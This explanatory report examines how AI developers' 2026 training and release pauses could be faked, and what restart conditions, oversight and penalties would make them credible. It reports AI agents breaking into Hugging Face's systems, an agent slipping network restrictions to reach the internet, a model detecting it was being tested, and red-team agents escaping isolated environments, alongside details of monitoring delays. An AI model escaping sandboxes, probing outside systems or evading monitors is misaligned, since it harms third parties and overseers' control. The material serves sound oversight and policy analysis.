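# Restart conditions and outside oversight that make an AI pause hard to fake

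## What an AI pause is and how one could be faked

An AI pause is a developer's announced halt to a stated activity, such as training a model, using it inside the company or releasing it to the public. The relevant developers are the few at the frontier, which build the most capable models. Two of them, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), announced pauses in 2026, citing safety. Outsiders had to trust much of what the companies said because developers keep their training schedules and computers private.

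Most pauses are partial. The scope of a pause is which activities, models and computing clusters it covers and which it exempts. A restart condition, also called a resumption criterion, is a stated test that the developer must meet before resuming the paused activity. A company can announce a pause without publishing its scope or restart condition, but then the public learns very little from the announcement.

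### The stages of building a model

Development starts with pretraining, in which the company runs a very large body of data through a new model until the model acquires its basic abilities. This is the most expensive and slowest stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a 2024 interview that it takes months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, as covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Training runs have since grown. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to train GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it launched in September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

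Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, people or automated graders score the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. In many current runs the model can also use tools and write and execute code, so the training itself poses some risk to other computers. OpenAI halted this stage for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of the halt.

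Staff can then use a trained model inside the company to write code, run experiments and help build its successor, without ever releasing it to customers. The 2024 Understanding AI article *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but kept it back and used it to produce training data for a smaller one. If SemiAnalysis was right, Anthropic was improving its products with a model that nobody could buy. OpenAI now has a separate check for internal use. Its system card for Astra (the safety document that accompanies a model) lists an alignment evaluation that can block the model from internal use. Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developers intend and stays responsive to human oversight.

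Public release is the last stage and the only one that outsiders can watch directly. It too can be partial. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first, while other users would get a more restricted version.

A developer can halt any one of these stages and continue the others, so "we have paused" has no fixed meaning. Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026, for example, covered a delay to pretraining, a later date for the full internal deployment of another model, and a pause in the general release of new frontier models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. News headlines focused on different halts. WPXI ran *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, while Scripps News ran *Anthropic is pausing the release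 of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Someone who saw only the first headline would have had a different idea of what had stopped than someone who saw only the second.

The word "pause" can also refer either to AI development in general or to some of one company's activities. The essay that carried the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei was writing about AI development in general, while his own company had halted some of its activities. Companies tend to prefer the milder term "pacing" for what they do. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* said of OpenAI and Anthropic, "But neither is stopping." *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that if companies stopped training stronger models tomorrow, people could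 still use today's chatbots as before.

### Five ways a pause can mislead

The easiest way to fake a pause is to stop something that was going to stop anyway. Suppose a developer whose new data centre opens in March announces in January that it will not begin pretraining until March, for safety reasons. To detect this, an outsider needs a copy of the schedule from before the announcement that the company could not have altered later, and some evidence of whether the chips and data were ready.

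Ordinary delays in AI development are common enough that a company could pass one off as a safety pause. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) attributed a lull in the growth of pretraining to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways of improving models. In that article, Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a single training run large enough to continue the old trend would have occupied around half of them for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve users and run experiments. Nobody described the lull as a safety measure, but a company in the same position could have. Companies also delay releases for commercial reasons. When Meta postponed a model code-named Avocado in March 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Avocado on Ice* (2026) described a choice between shipping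 a subpar product and losing momentum to rivals.

A developer can also choose a scope so narrow that little changes. For example, it might suspend its largest reinforcement learning run and give the idle chips to six medium-sized runs on the same model. To detect this, an outsider would need a full list of training runs before and after the announcement, with the computing power each one uses, because the announcement itself normally describes only the part that stopped. Partial scope is weak evidence of bad faith, though. OpenAI kept smaller runs going while its largest was on hold, saying it wanted to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards before scaling up. Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research at Anthropic was continuing and would make up part of the delay, UA.News reported. Both companies disclosed these exemptions, but an outsider cannot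 work out from either disclosure how much the pause slowed progress.

Moving the work under another label is harder to spot. A developer could bar a new model from "capabilities research" but let the same engineers use it for "safety research" that happens to speed up the next training run. To detect this, an outsider would need the log of jobs that used the model and someone independent of the company to judge what each job was for. The two kinds of work overlap in practice. OpenAI counts better reward models, which score behaviour during reinforcement learning, among its alignment techniques, but a better reward model may well produce a more capable model too. Anthropic's November announcement included a rule that depends on the same distinction. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company will not use it for research that makes future models more capable, but it may use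 it for safety and security work.

A developer can also loosen the restart test once it becomes inconvenient. For example, a company might promise not to resume training until its hired attackers can no longer break out of the test environment. After they break out again, it could change the condition to "break-outs are promptly detected". To detect this, an outsider needs every dated version of the condition and the result under the original wording.

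Developers have revised safety commitments before they came due. In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that ties safeguards to a model's abilities, to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. It released a third-level model in May 2025 without defining the fourth level in the detail it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The policy's main version history did not flag the dropped promise, though a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it. In February 2026 Anthropic also rolled back a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*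 (2026). OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Rodriguez.

A company can revise its commitments without cheating. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that commitments of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y" are early attempts that companies should revise as they learn, and he considers frequent revision a healthy sign. An honest revision differs from a convenient one mostly in whether the company changed the test before or after failing it, and whether it published the old wording next to the new.

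The last method is the quiet restart, in which a developer resumes the paused activity without telling the public at the time. A company might announce a halt in May, start again in June, and mention this in a technical report in August. To catch this, an outsider needs the actual restart date, from computing records or from someone with access to them. Late disclosure of the pause itself also prevents outside checks. OpenAI disclosed its two-week halt in August 2026 only after it had ended, so nobody outside could have checked it while it lasted.

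### The suspicion, and what can be said against it

Companies have motives to fake a pause. A reputation for caution may help them with regulators and recruits. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI's effort was legitimate and that more of its researchers would leave without a pause. An insincere developer would also benefit from keeping its researchers. Both firms were also preparing to list their shares, and Homeland Security Newswire asked in the headline of *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* whether the slowdown was a safety pause or a strategic retreat.

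The most pointed version of the complaint came from the blog Tech Trenches, in a post after the announcement of 30 November. The author criticized Anthropic's decision to move the start of pretraining from November to January, which the company made public eleven days after its shares began trading, and asked how anyone outside would know that the pause happened. Outsiders had not seen the original November date and will not see when pretraining begins. Anthropic has also said that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, which leaves the company as the only judge of whether that progress is good enough. The author makes the same point about the 14-day rule. Amodei's essay allows that an evaluator could judge which research counts as safety work, but does not say that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a log.

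The post's author believes that Anthropic did postpone something, a concession that limits the post's argument. On 26 October, before the listing, Anthropic filed a prospectus telling investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing shows that the company had recorded a delay before November, when it says training was due to start. It doesn't show how firm the November date was, or whether the chips and data would have been ready by then.

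So the critic has shown that outsiders cannot confirm the pause, not that it was fake. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, notes that a data centre training a new model looks exactly the same from outside as one answering users' questions. If a company made a real sacrifice by stopping training but kept its records to itself, outsiders could not distinguish it from a company that had stopped nothing.

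Some observers instead judge developers by their character. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on long experience of corporate spin to conclude that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". He may be right, but outsiders cannot check that judgement, and sincere people can still restart too early. The developer therefore has to supply evidence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked for this when he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Supplying evidence carries risk even for an honest company, because the records that would prove a pause also contain trade secrets. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, this is one reason developers have given outside evaluators less access than they promised.

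### Three questions, and who might answer them

"Is the pause genuine?" runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

Whether a pause is real depends on what the developer would have done otherwise and on how much of the work stopped. The evidence is in the developer's schedules from before the pause and in the scope of the pause.

Only current information, such as records of what the chips are running and which jobs use the restricted model, can show whether the developer is keeping to the pause. A developer that relabels paused work or quietly restarts it is breaking the pause.

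The evidence on whether a restart is justified concerns safety. It covers what the restart condition required, whether the developer met it, and whether the condition was sensible in the first place. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in remarks quoted by Axios that a fixed delay is the wrong measure and that developers should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards.

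A developer can truly halt a training run and still release a model without good justification. Rodriguez calls OpenAI's halt of its biggest training run expensive and admirable. She then reports that Astra detected around half the time that it was being tested, that the testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI held that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Proof that the training run had stopped would not resolve this dispute, which is about whether going ahead was justified.

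Three kinds of body might answer these questions in the developer's place:

- A board or trust holds legal power over the company from within; at Anthropic, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, the founders chose to cede control of the board to experts with a limited financial stake.
- An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's, and who can check whether the company follows the practices it claims, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the role.
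- A government tester is a public body that tests frontier models, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States or the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom.

Any of them could be asked for a sign-off, which is a named body's recorded agreement that the developer has met a restart condition. A sign-off is binding only if the developer cannot restart without it.

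## What was stopped, disclosed and restarted in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that they had halted parts of their work. Nearly every date in the record comes from the companies' own statements, which news organisations mostly repeated. Where press reports disagree, those statements can usually settle what a company claimed, but they don't independently confirm when its computers stopped.

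News reports also tend to merge OpenAI's halts into one. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted the September pause as the second time in three months that OpenAI had halted development. OpenAI's own posts describe at least four halts in July and August alone, which each had a different scope and did not all end at the same time.

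### OpenAI's first halts in July

On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had halted internal use of a model built for long tasks and had since restored limited access. The public therefore learned of the halt only after the partial restart.

Another halt followed the break-in at Hugging Face. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some inference in its research clusters immediately after the incident. Inference means running a trained model to get answers or actions from it. The pause covered frontier models in runs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet.

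OpenAI restored a more limited way of executing code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the remaining workloads individually to decide whether each could safely resume. Some resumed under new controls, while others needed changes first. The pause therefore had no single end date, and OpenAI did not publish a list of the workloads or the dates they resumed.

The company also shut down one model altogether. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said the unreleased model involved in the break-in was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. Staff had deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. OpenAI lost research time by shutting it down but did not delay a product, because the prototype had no release date.

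According to the same update, no model planned for upcoming release took part in the break-in. The next pause, however, did cover models meant for release. OpenAI attributed that pause to weakness in its training environments and did not claim that the models it stopped training had attacked anyone.

### The two-week pause in reinforcement learning

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment". It used the time to strengthen its research environments, red-team them (deliberately attack them to find weaknesses) and extend its monitoring to more of its work. Its 1 September post described the scope slightly differently, as "certain frontier training (including certain training for Astra)". Neither description includes the number of training runs stopped or the share of the company's computing power they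 had been using.

OpenAI wrote in a later post that the pause "did not halt all research", and Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the disclosure that smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing.

OpenAI did not say when the two weeks began or ended. It said only that they came after the Hugging Face incident, and Condon places the halt in July. If training stopped in July, the two weeks were over by 14 August at the latest, at least four days before the disclosure. The one earlier public hint came at Black Hat, a cybersecurity conference in early August, where members of OpenAI's technical staff said the company was slowing down testing while it upgraded its security practices, as Axios reported on 7 August. People who heard this learned that testing had slowed, but not that reinforcement learning had stopped or what would allow it to resume.

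There was therefore no published restart condition to hold the company to. What exists is a description, written afterwards, of the security work:

- Jobs that run code written by a model now need stronger isolation from other systems.
- Network controls should prevent a single compromised job from opening a path to the internet or to other internal networks.
- OpenAI is investing in automated tests that use its own models to attack these barriers continuously.

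OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had "defined and started implementing" the stronger security requirements, so the repairs were still unfinished when the two weeks ended and reinforcement learning resumed. That is compatible with a careful restart, since OpenAI was clearing workloads one by one.

OpenAI now requires its new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which preceded Astra. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the inference it covers.

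OpenAI itself decided when to resume. Neither its August post nor its September post names an outside body whose agreement it needed.

A separate halt applied to Astra. On 7 August OpenAI determined that the model might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. OpenAI required its strictest security for any workload involving Astra, and on 18 August a "significant number" of these workloads had yet to move to environments that met the standard. The company prioritized moving safety and alignment work. The restart condition was fairly clear, since a workload could resume once it met the new security standard, but OpenAI gave no date by which every workload had done so.

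### OpenAI's largest training run

OpenAI also said in its August disclosure that its "largest planned frontier RL run" (RL stands for reinforcement learning) remained on hold. Smaller runs continued and were also meant to supply more evidence of alignment, but OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough.

The run restarted on 28 August, ten days after that post. OpenAI announced the restart four days later, on 1 September, a short delay compared with the one in October. OpenAI said it restarted the run because new safety and security requirements for the training environment were in place.

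That reason covers only part of what OpenAI had said in August. The September post does include alignment results, including one test in which Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems when given very hard tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases. But OpenAI used these results to support releasing Astra, while the run on hold was for future versions of the model. OpenAI did not say which findings had convinced it that the larger run could go ahead.

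The two posts also leave it unclear whether the run had begun when it was halted. The August post described the run as "planned", which suggests that it had not. In September OpenAI said it had "restarted" a run that it had "previously paused", which suggests that the run was already under way. The halt therefore either interrupted work that was using computing power or only postponed the run's start.

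On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It called the pause temporary and gave no date or condition for resuming them.

### The September pause

OpenAI's widest pause began with an incident in a single training run. An agent that was supposed to have no live internet access found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's incident report at length.

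OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. The second held up better, since the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

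The run continued for about two and a half hours after the reviewer picked up the alert. OpenAI had expected it to stop automatically. When it did not, staff were confused about whether to stop it, and they eventually did so by hand. A rule OpenAI had published in August required staff to pause the activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert had that priority, they stopped the run about two hours late.

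Reports give two dates for the incident. A syndicated NDTV report gives 2 September, while Business Standard and Exame give 20 September, citing OpenAI's report. The later date is almost certainly right, because OpenAI has said that it resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after its pause began.

The figure of 11 days may overstate how long the company-wide halt lasted. OpenAI wrote that it stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause everything else. Condon dates the decision to halt development to 25 September, the day OpenAI updated its incident report. He places it a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. If Condon's timing is right, the company-wide halt lasted six days, and OpenAI counted the 11 days from when it stopped the one run.

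The pause's stated scope was broad, covering all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for OpenAI's most capable models. It did not cover less capable models or any use of the top models without tools. When OpenAI announced the restart, it said it had resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" of its frontier models, but did not mention pretraining. An outsider cannot tell from these two statements whether OpenAI had any pretraining under way and stopped it.

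OpenAI stated the restart condition in two ways. Its report said the company would confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more red-teaming before resuming training. In the statement that Condon quotes, training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. An outsider could at least ask for evidence of the two steps in the report, but only OpenAI can know when it is confident. The company also said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

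One part of the halt was permanent. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident, even though the scoring used in its training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

OpenAI says it carried out both steps before restarting. It blocked the route at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments, using code and hints from its researchers. According to results quoted by ANI, the agents found previously unknown weaknesses that let them get out of isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors.

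These results do not show that escape had become impossible, and OpenAI did not claim that they did. Exame notes that the research systems still have the outside connections they need to operate, that OpenAI accepts that future models may find other gaps, and that the company itself judged the protections sufficient.

OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That was 22 days after training resumed, and it is the earliest known notice. Unless OpenAI posted an earlier notice that news coverage missed, this was a quiet restart, and for three weeks the public's latest information was that training had stopped.

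Part of the delay may have an innocent explanation. During the tests, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in a data compression tool that many other companies use, and publishing the details before the tool's maintainers had released a fix would have helped attackers. That would be a good reason to withhold the technical findings, but OpenAI could still have announced on 1 October that training had resumed.

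The announcement came a day after the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

### Anthropic's pause in August

Anthropic's position changed over the same summer. On 14 August, according to Axios, it said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published. On 31 August, the company disclosed in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

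The two statements are compatible, because the first concerned whole models and the second particular tests and training settings. Headline readers could easily have missed the difference. Fortune described the steps at both companies as "training pauses" and wrote that the rivals now appeared to be competing over which was more attuned to safety.

Anthropic's pause is less well documented than OpenAI's. Its exact start and end dates are unconfirmed, as is any test the company set itself for resuming.

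### Anthropic's delay to pretraining

Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January. Unlike with the halts above, the company disclosed this delay before the work was due to start, first in the prospectus of 26 October. Five weeks later, Amodei wrote in an essay that the delay was six weeks or more.

If the delay is exactly six weeks and ends in January, pretraining was originally due to begin on or after 20 November. If the delay is longer, the original start date could have been earlier.

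WPXI reported Amodei as saying that no specific security problem had prompted the decision, and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and needed the time to reach them.

Mathur gives the fullest account of how Anthropic is using the delay. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which should make it harder to steal their weights (the numbers that determine how a model operates). It says it has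 found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it is replacing some outside software with its own. It is also checking whether major advances in its algorithms are safe, and whether it can still monitor the resulting models, before using those advances in training.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. According to thezvi, the essay does not explain how Amodei would recognise that point.

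The restart condition combines a date with Anthropic's own judgement of its progress. The company has promised to extend the delay if progress falls short, so the condition is stricter than a fixed delay, which would end regardless of the state of the safeguards.

The same essay announced the pause in the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News reported that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development, but it reported no end date. Anthropic had continued to release models in the preceding months, including updates to its most capable lines, Mythos and Fable, so the pause changed its recent practice. Amodei described the delays in launching models, both inside the company and commercially, as "costly". By contrast, the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for capabilities research is a standing rule that applies to each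 new frontier model and ends automatically.

### The pauses side by side

A dash in the table marks a detail that remains unconfirmed. All dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Began | Public learned | Restart condition | Who judged it | Work resumed | Restart disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: long-task model | Internal use | — | Before 20 July | 20 July | — | — | Limited access before 20 July | 20 July |
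| OpenAI: research inference | Frontier-model runs that could execute code or use internet-capable tools | — | July, straight after the Hugging Face incident | 18 August | Case-by-case safety review | OpenAI | In stages | 18 August, for some workloads |
| OpenAI: two-week pause | Reinforcement learning on latest models meant for release | Smaller-scale training; some other research | July, according to Condon | 18 August | None published in advance | OpenAI | After two weeks; exact date — | 18 August |
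| OpenAI: Astra workloads | Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met the standard | By 18 August | August | Move to an environment that meets the standard | OpenAI | In stages; completion date — | — |
| OpenAI: largest run | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | — | 18 August | Safeguards checked; more evidence of alignment | OpenAI | 28 August | 1 September |
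| OpenAI: September pause | All training, evaluation and tool-using inference on the most capable models | Less capable models; use without tools | 20 September for one run; the rest by 25 September | 25 September | Gap closed and more red-teaming done | OpenAI | 1 October, except the model involved | 23 October |
| Anthropic: August pause | External cybersecurity evaluations; higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | — | — | 31 August | — | — | — | — |
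| Anthropic: pretraining delay | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Smaller-scale research | November, the original start date | 26 October; details on 30 November | Satisfactory progress on safety by January | Anthropic | Planned for January 2027 | Pending |
| Anthropic: release pause | General release of new advanced models | — | By 30 November | 30 November | Safety and security keep up with development | — | — | — |

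## Why a promise to stay stopped needs a penalty

A developer can mean its promise to pause and still prefer to break it later. Suppose a company halts a training run in March and sincerely promises not to restart until it has repaired its security. It is level with its rivals at the time, so losing a few weeks would do it little harm. By May, two rivals have released stronger models and the repairs are behind schedule, so restarting early is now worth far more to the company. Outsiders who can foresee this have reason to doubt the promise from the start.

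Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls a commitment credible if the other side believes the promiser will keep it. In game theory, the other side believes this because keeping the promise will be the promiser's best choice when the time comes. The paper asks how the United States could assure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which is much harder than promising to leave a training run switched off.

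Two of the difficulties they describe also apply to a paused developer. In the "power shift problem", the gain from breaking the promise grows larger than a penalty that looked large when the promise was made. In the "type shift problem", the people in charge are replaced or change their minds. A chief executive who announces a pause in good faith may have left by the time it becomes expensive.

### Paying now and paying later

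The economist Thomas Schelling worked on a similar problem in the 1950s, when the United States needed other countries to believe that it would go to war to defend its interests abroad. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts his argument that a state becomes more credible by tying its own hands. Patell and Guest note that Schelling saw a paradox in this, because a state can gain power over an adversary by giving up some of its own options. A paused developer is trying to reassure others rather than threaten them, but it too becomes easier to believe if it gives up some of its freedom to change course.

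Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to back up their words. They sink costs when they spend resources in advance, for example by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they expose themselves to a later penalty for backing down, such as punishment by voters at home. According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, Fearon's analysis separated signalling from commitment, which scholars had often confused. Spending resources in advance may signal what a company wants today, but only a penalty that depends on its later conduct gives it a new reason to keep its word.

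CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in its 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions*. The brief adds instalment costs, which the sender bears in the future, and reducible costs, which the sender bears up front but can recover through later conduct. Anthropic decided early on to hold back Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, and the brief classes that decision as an instalment cost.

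Patell and Guest define an instalment cost more strictly, as one the sender must pay whatever it does later. The cost of a pause does not meet that definition, because a company that restarts stops paying. Each week of an honest pause costs money that the company could save by breaking its promise.

The table sorts the main pause devices by the kind of cost they involve. Patell and Guest use a separate term, "foreclosure guarantee", for an arrangement that makes the later choice difficult or impossible. Of the devices in the table, a binding sign-off comes closest to this.

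| Device | Kind of cost | Effect on a later decision to restart |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips and delayed products | Sunk, once the weeks have passed | None |
| Published restart condition | Tied hands | Makes an early restart a breach that others can point to |
| Binding sign-off by a board, trust or government tester | Tied hands, close to foreclosure | Removes the company's power to restart alone |
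| Embedded evaluator or checks on chips | Instalment | Makes detection more likely but adds no penalty |
| Money in escrow | Reducible | Costs the company its deposit if it restarts early |

### How large the penalty must be

Let G be what a company gains by restarting quietly instead of staying stopped. Let q be the probability that someone detects the restart, and P the cost to the company if they do. A company that stays stopped gains nothing by this measure, while one that restarts quietly can expect to gain G − qP. The penalty therefore deters a quiet restart only if

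qP > G.

Suppose, for illustration, that G is $300 million and P is $2 billion. The probability of detection must then exceed 15%. If that probability is only 2%, P must exceed $15 billion.

No developer has published a figure for G, but Amodei has given a rough idea of how much a developer can lose by waiting. He wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". G can also rise during a pause. If a rival's release doubles G to $600 million while P stays at $2 billion, the required probability of detection doubles to 30%.

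Sunk costs cancel out in this calculation. If the company has already lost an amount S by pausing, it ends with −S if it stays stopped and G − qP − S if it restarts, so the difference is still G − qP. The sacrifice could still be evidence of sincerity if sincere companies were more willing to make it than insincere ones. Patell and Guest doubt that this holds for states that see a chance of decisive advantage, since an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does and would willingly accept the same loss.

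A developer that fakes a pause may lose less than an honest one, because it can start using its chips again sooner. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this weakness "fakeability", defined as how hard it is to send a signal successfully without performing the action that goes with it.

Vague wording lowers P. A company that promised to wait until it was "confident" can restart at any time and claim that it was, and even someone who detects the restart cannot show that it broke its word. If critics could prove a breach in only a quarter of the cases they detected, the expected penalty after detection would fall from $2 billion to $500 million, and the probability of detection needed to deter a restart would rise from 15% to 60%. If they could prove a breach in fewer than 15% of cases, even certain detection would not deter the restart.

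*Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, an essay from June 2026, accuses the company of being deliberately vague in an earlier statement about slowing down. It makes a similar complaint about an OpenAI post on "slowing frontier development when needed". Nobody could show that either company had gone back on its statement, because neither said who would decide that slowing was needed.

Secrecy lowers q. During OpenAI's two-week halt, for example, outsiders could not have caught an early restart because they did not yet know about the halt. Evaluators and computing records could raise q, but deterrence depends on the company's own estimate of q, so a check that the company does not know about, or expects to evade, will not deter it.

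### Reputation and staff

If a company breaks a promise it made in a blog post, the only penalty that clearly applies is loss of reputation, since anyone who read the post can hold the company to it. Customers can leave, and legislators can stop believing what the company tells them. But nobody is obliged to do either, and the company can't know in advance how large the loss would be.

Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment as evidence that such audience costs can make assurances credible. But they caution that audiences may not mind a broken promise that benefited them, and that other parties can punish a promise-breaker only while they still have leverage over it. Both problems apply to AI companies. Customers who get a better model two months early have little reason to complain, and a company that has pulled ahead of its rivals may be hard to do without.

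The nearest test so far is OpenAI's restart on 1 October 2026, which it disclosed 22 days later. The Straits Times headlined its report "OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul", which does not suggest a scandal. OpenAI had not promised to announce a restart when it happened, so critics had no broken promise to cite. They would have had one if the September statement had committed the company to give notice within a day.

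Employees are better placed than the public to enforce a pause. They may know that a run has restarted, and a developer depends on a small number of researchers whom its rivals would hire. Andrew Freedman predicted that more of OpenAI's researchers would leave without a pause, which implies that some would also leave over a fake one, though no one is reported to have resigned over a secret restart.

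California law also protects some employees who report to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that they must reasonably believe that their employer has broken the state's frontier-AI law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Legislators removed contractors from these protections before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An employee who knows only that the company ended a voluntary pause early might not be protected either.

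### Securities and consumer law

A company faces more legal risk for a false statement in a prospectus than for one in a blog post. If a prospectus contains a materially false statement, the Securities and Exchange Commission and investors who bought the shares can sue. They could do so if Anthropic had invented the pretraining delay mentioned in its prospectus. A listed company's blog post can also lead to a fraud claim if it misleads people who trade the shares, but investors generally have to prove more to win.

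Securities law is a poor way to penalize a company for breaking a pause, because it protects investors, and an early restart may not cost them anything. It would probably bring the next product to market sooner. Anthropic's prospectus warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue, so investors who learned of a secret restart might conclude that this risk had shrunk. They would lose money mainly if exposure of the restart drove down the share price. There is no known securities case over an AI pause.

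Consumer-protection law looks more promising, and state attorneys general are already using it against OpenAI over its safety claims. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and also called its conduct a public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, despite assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the company's safety promises deceptive.

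If a court accepts that argument, a developer that falsely says it has stopped training could face the same kind of claim, even if it says so only in a blog post. The court has not ruled, and OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

The fines are small unless a court counts many violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If both were liable, a single misleading post, counted once, would cost them $5,000 in total, and the court would have to count 400,000 violations to reach the $2 billion in the example above.

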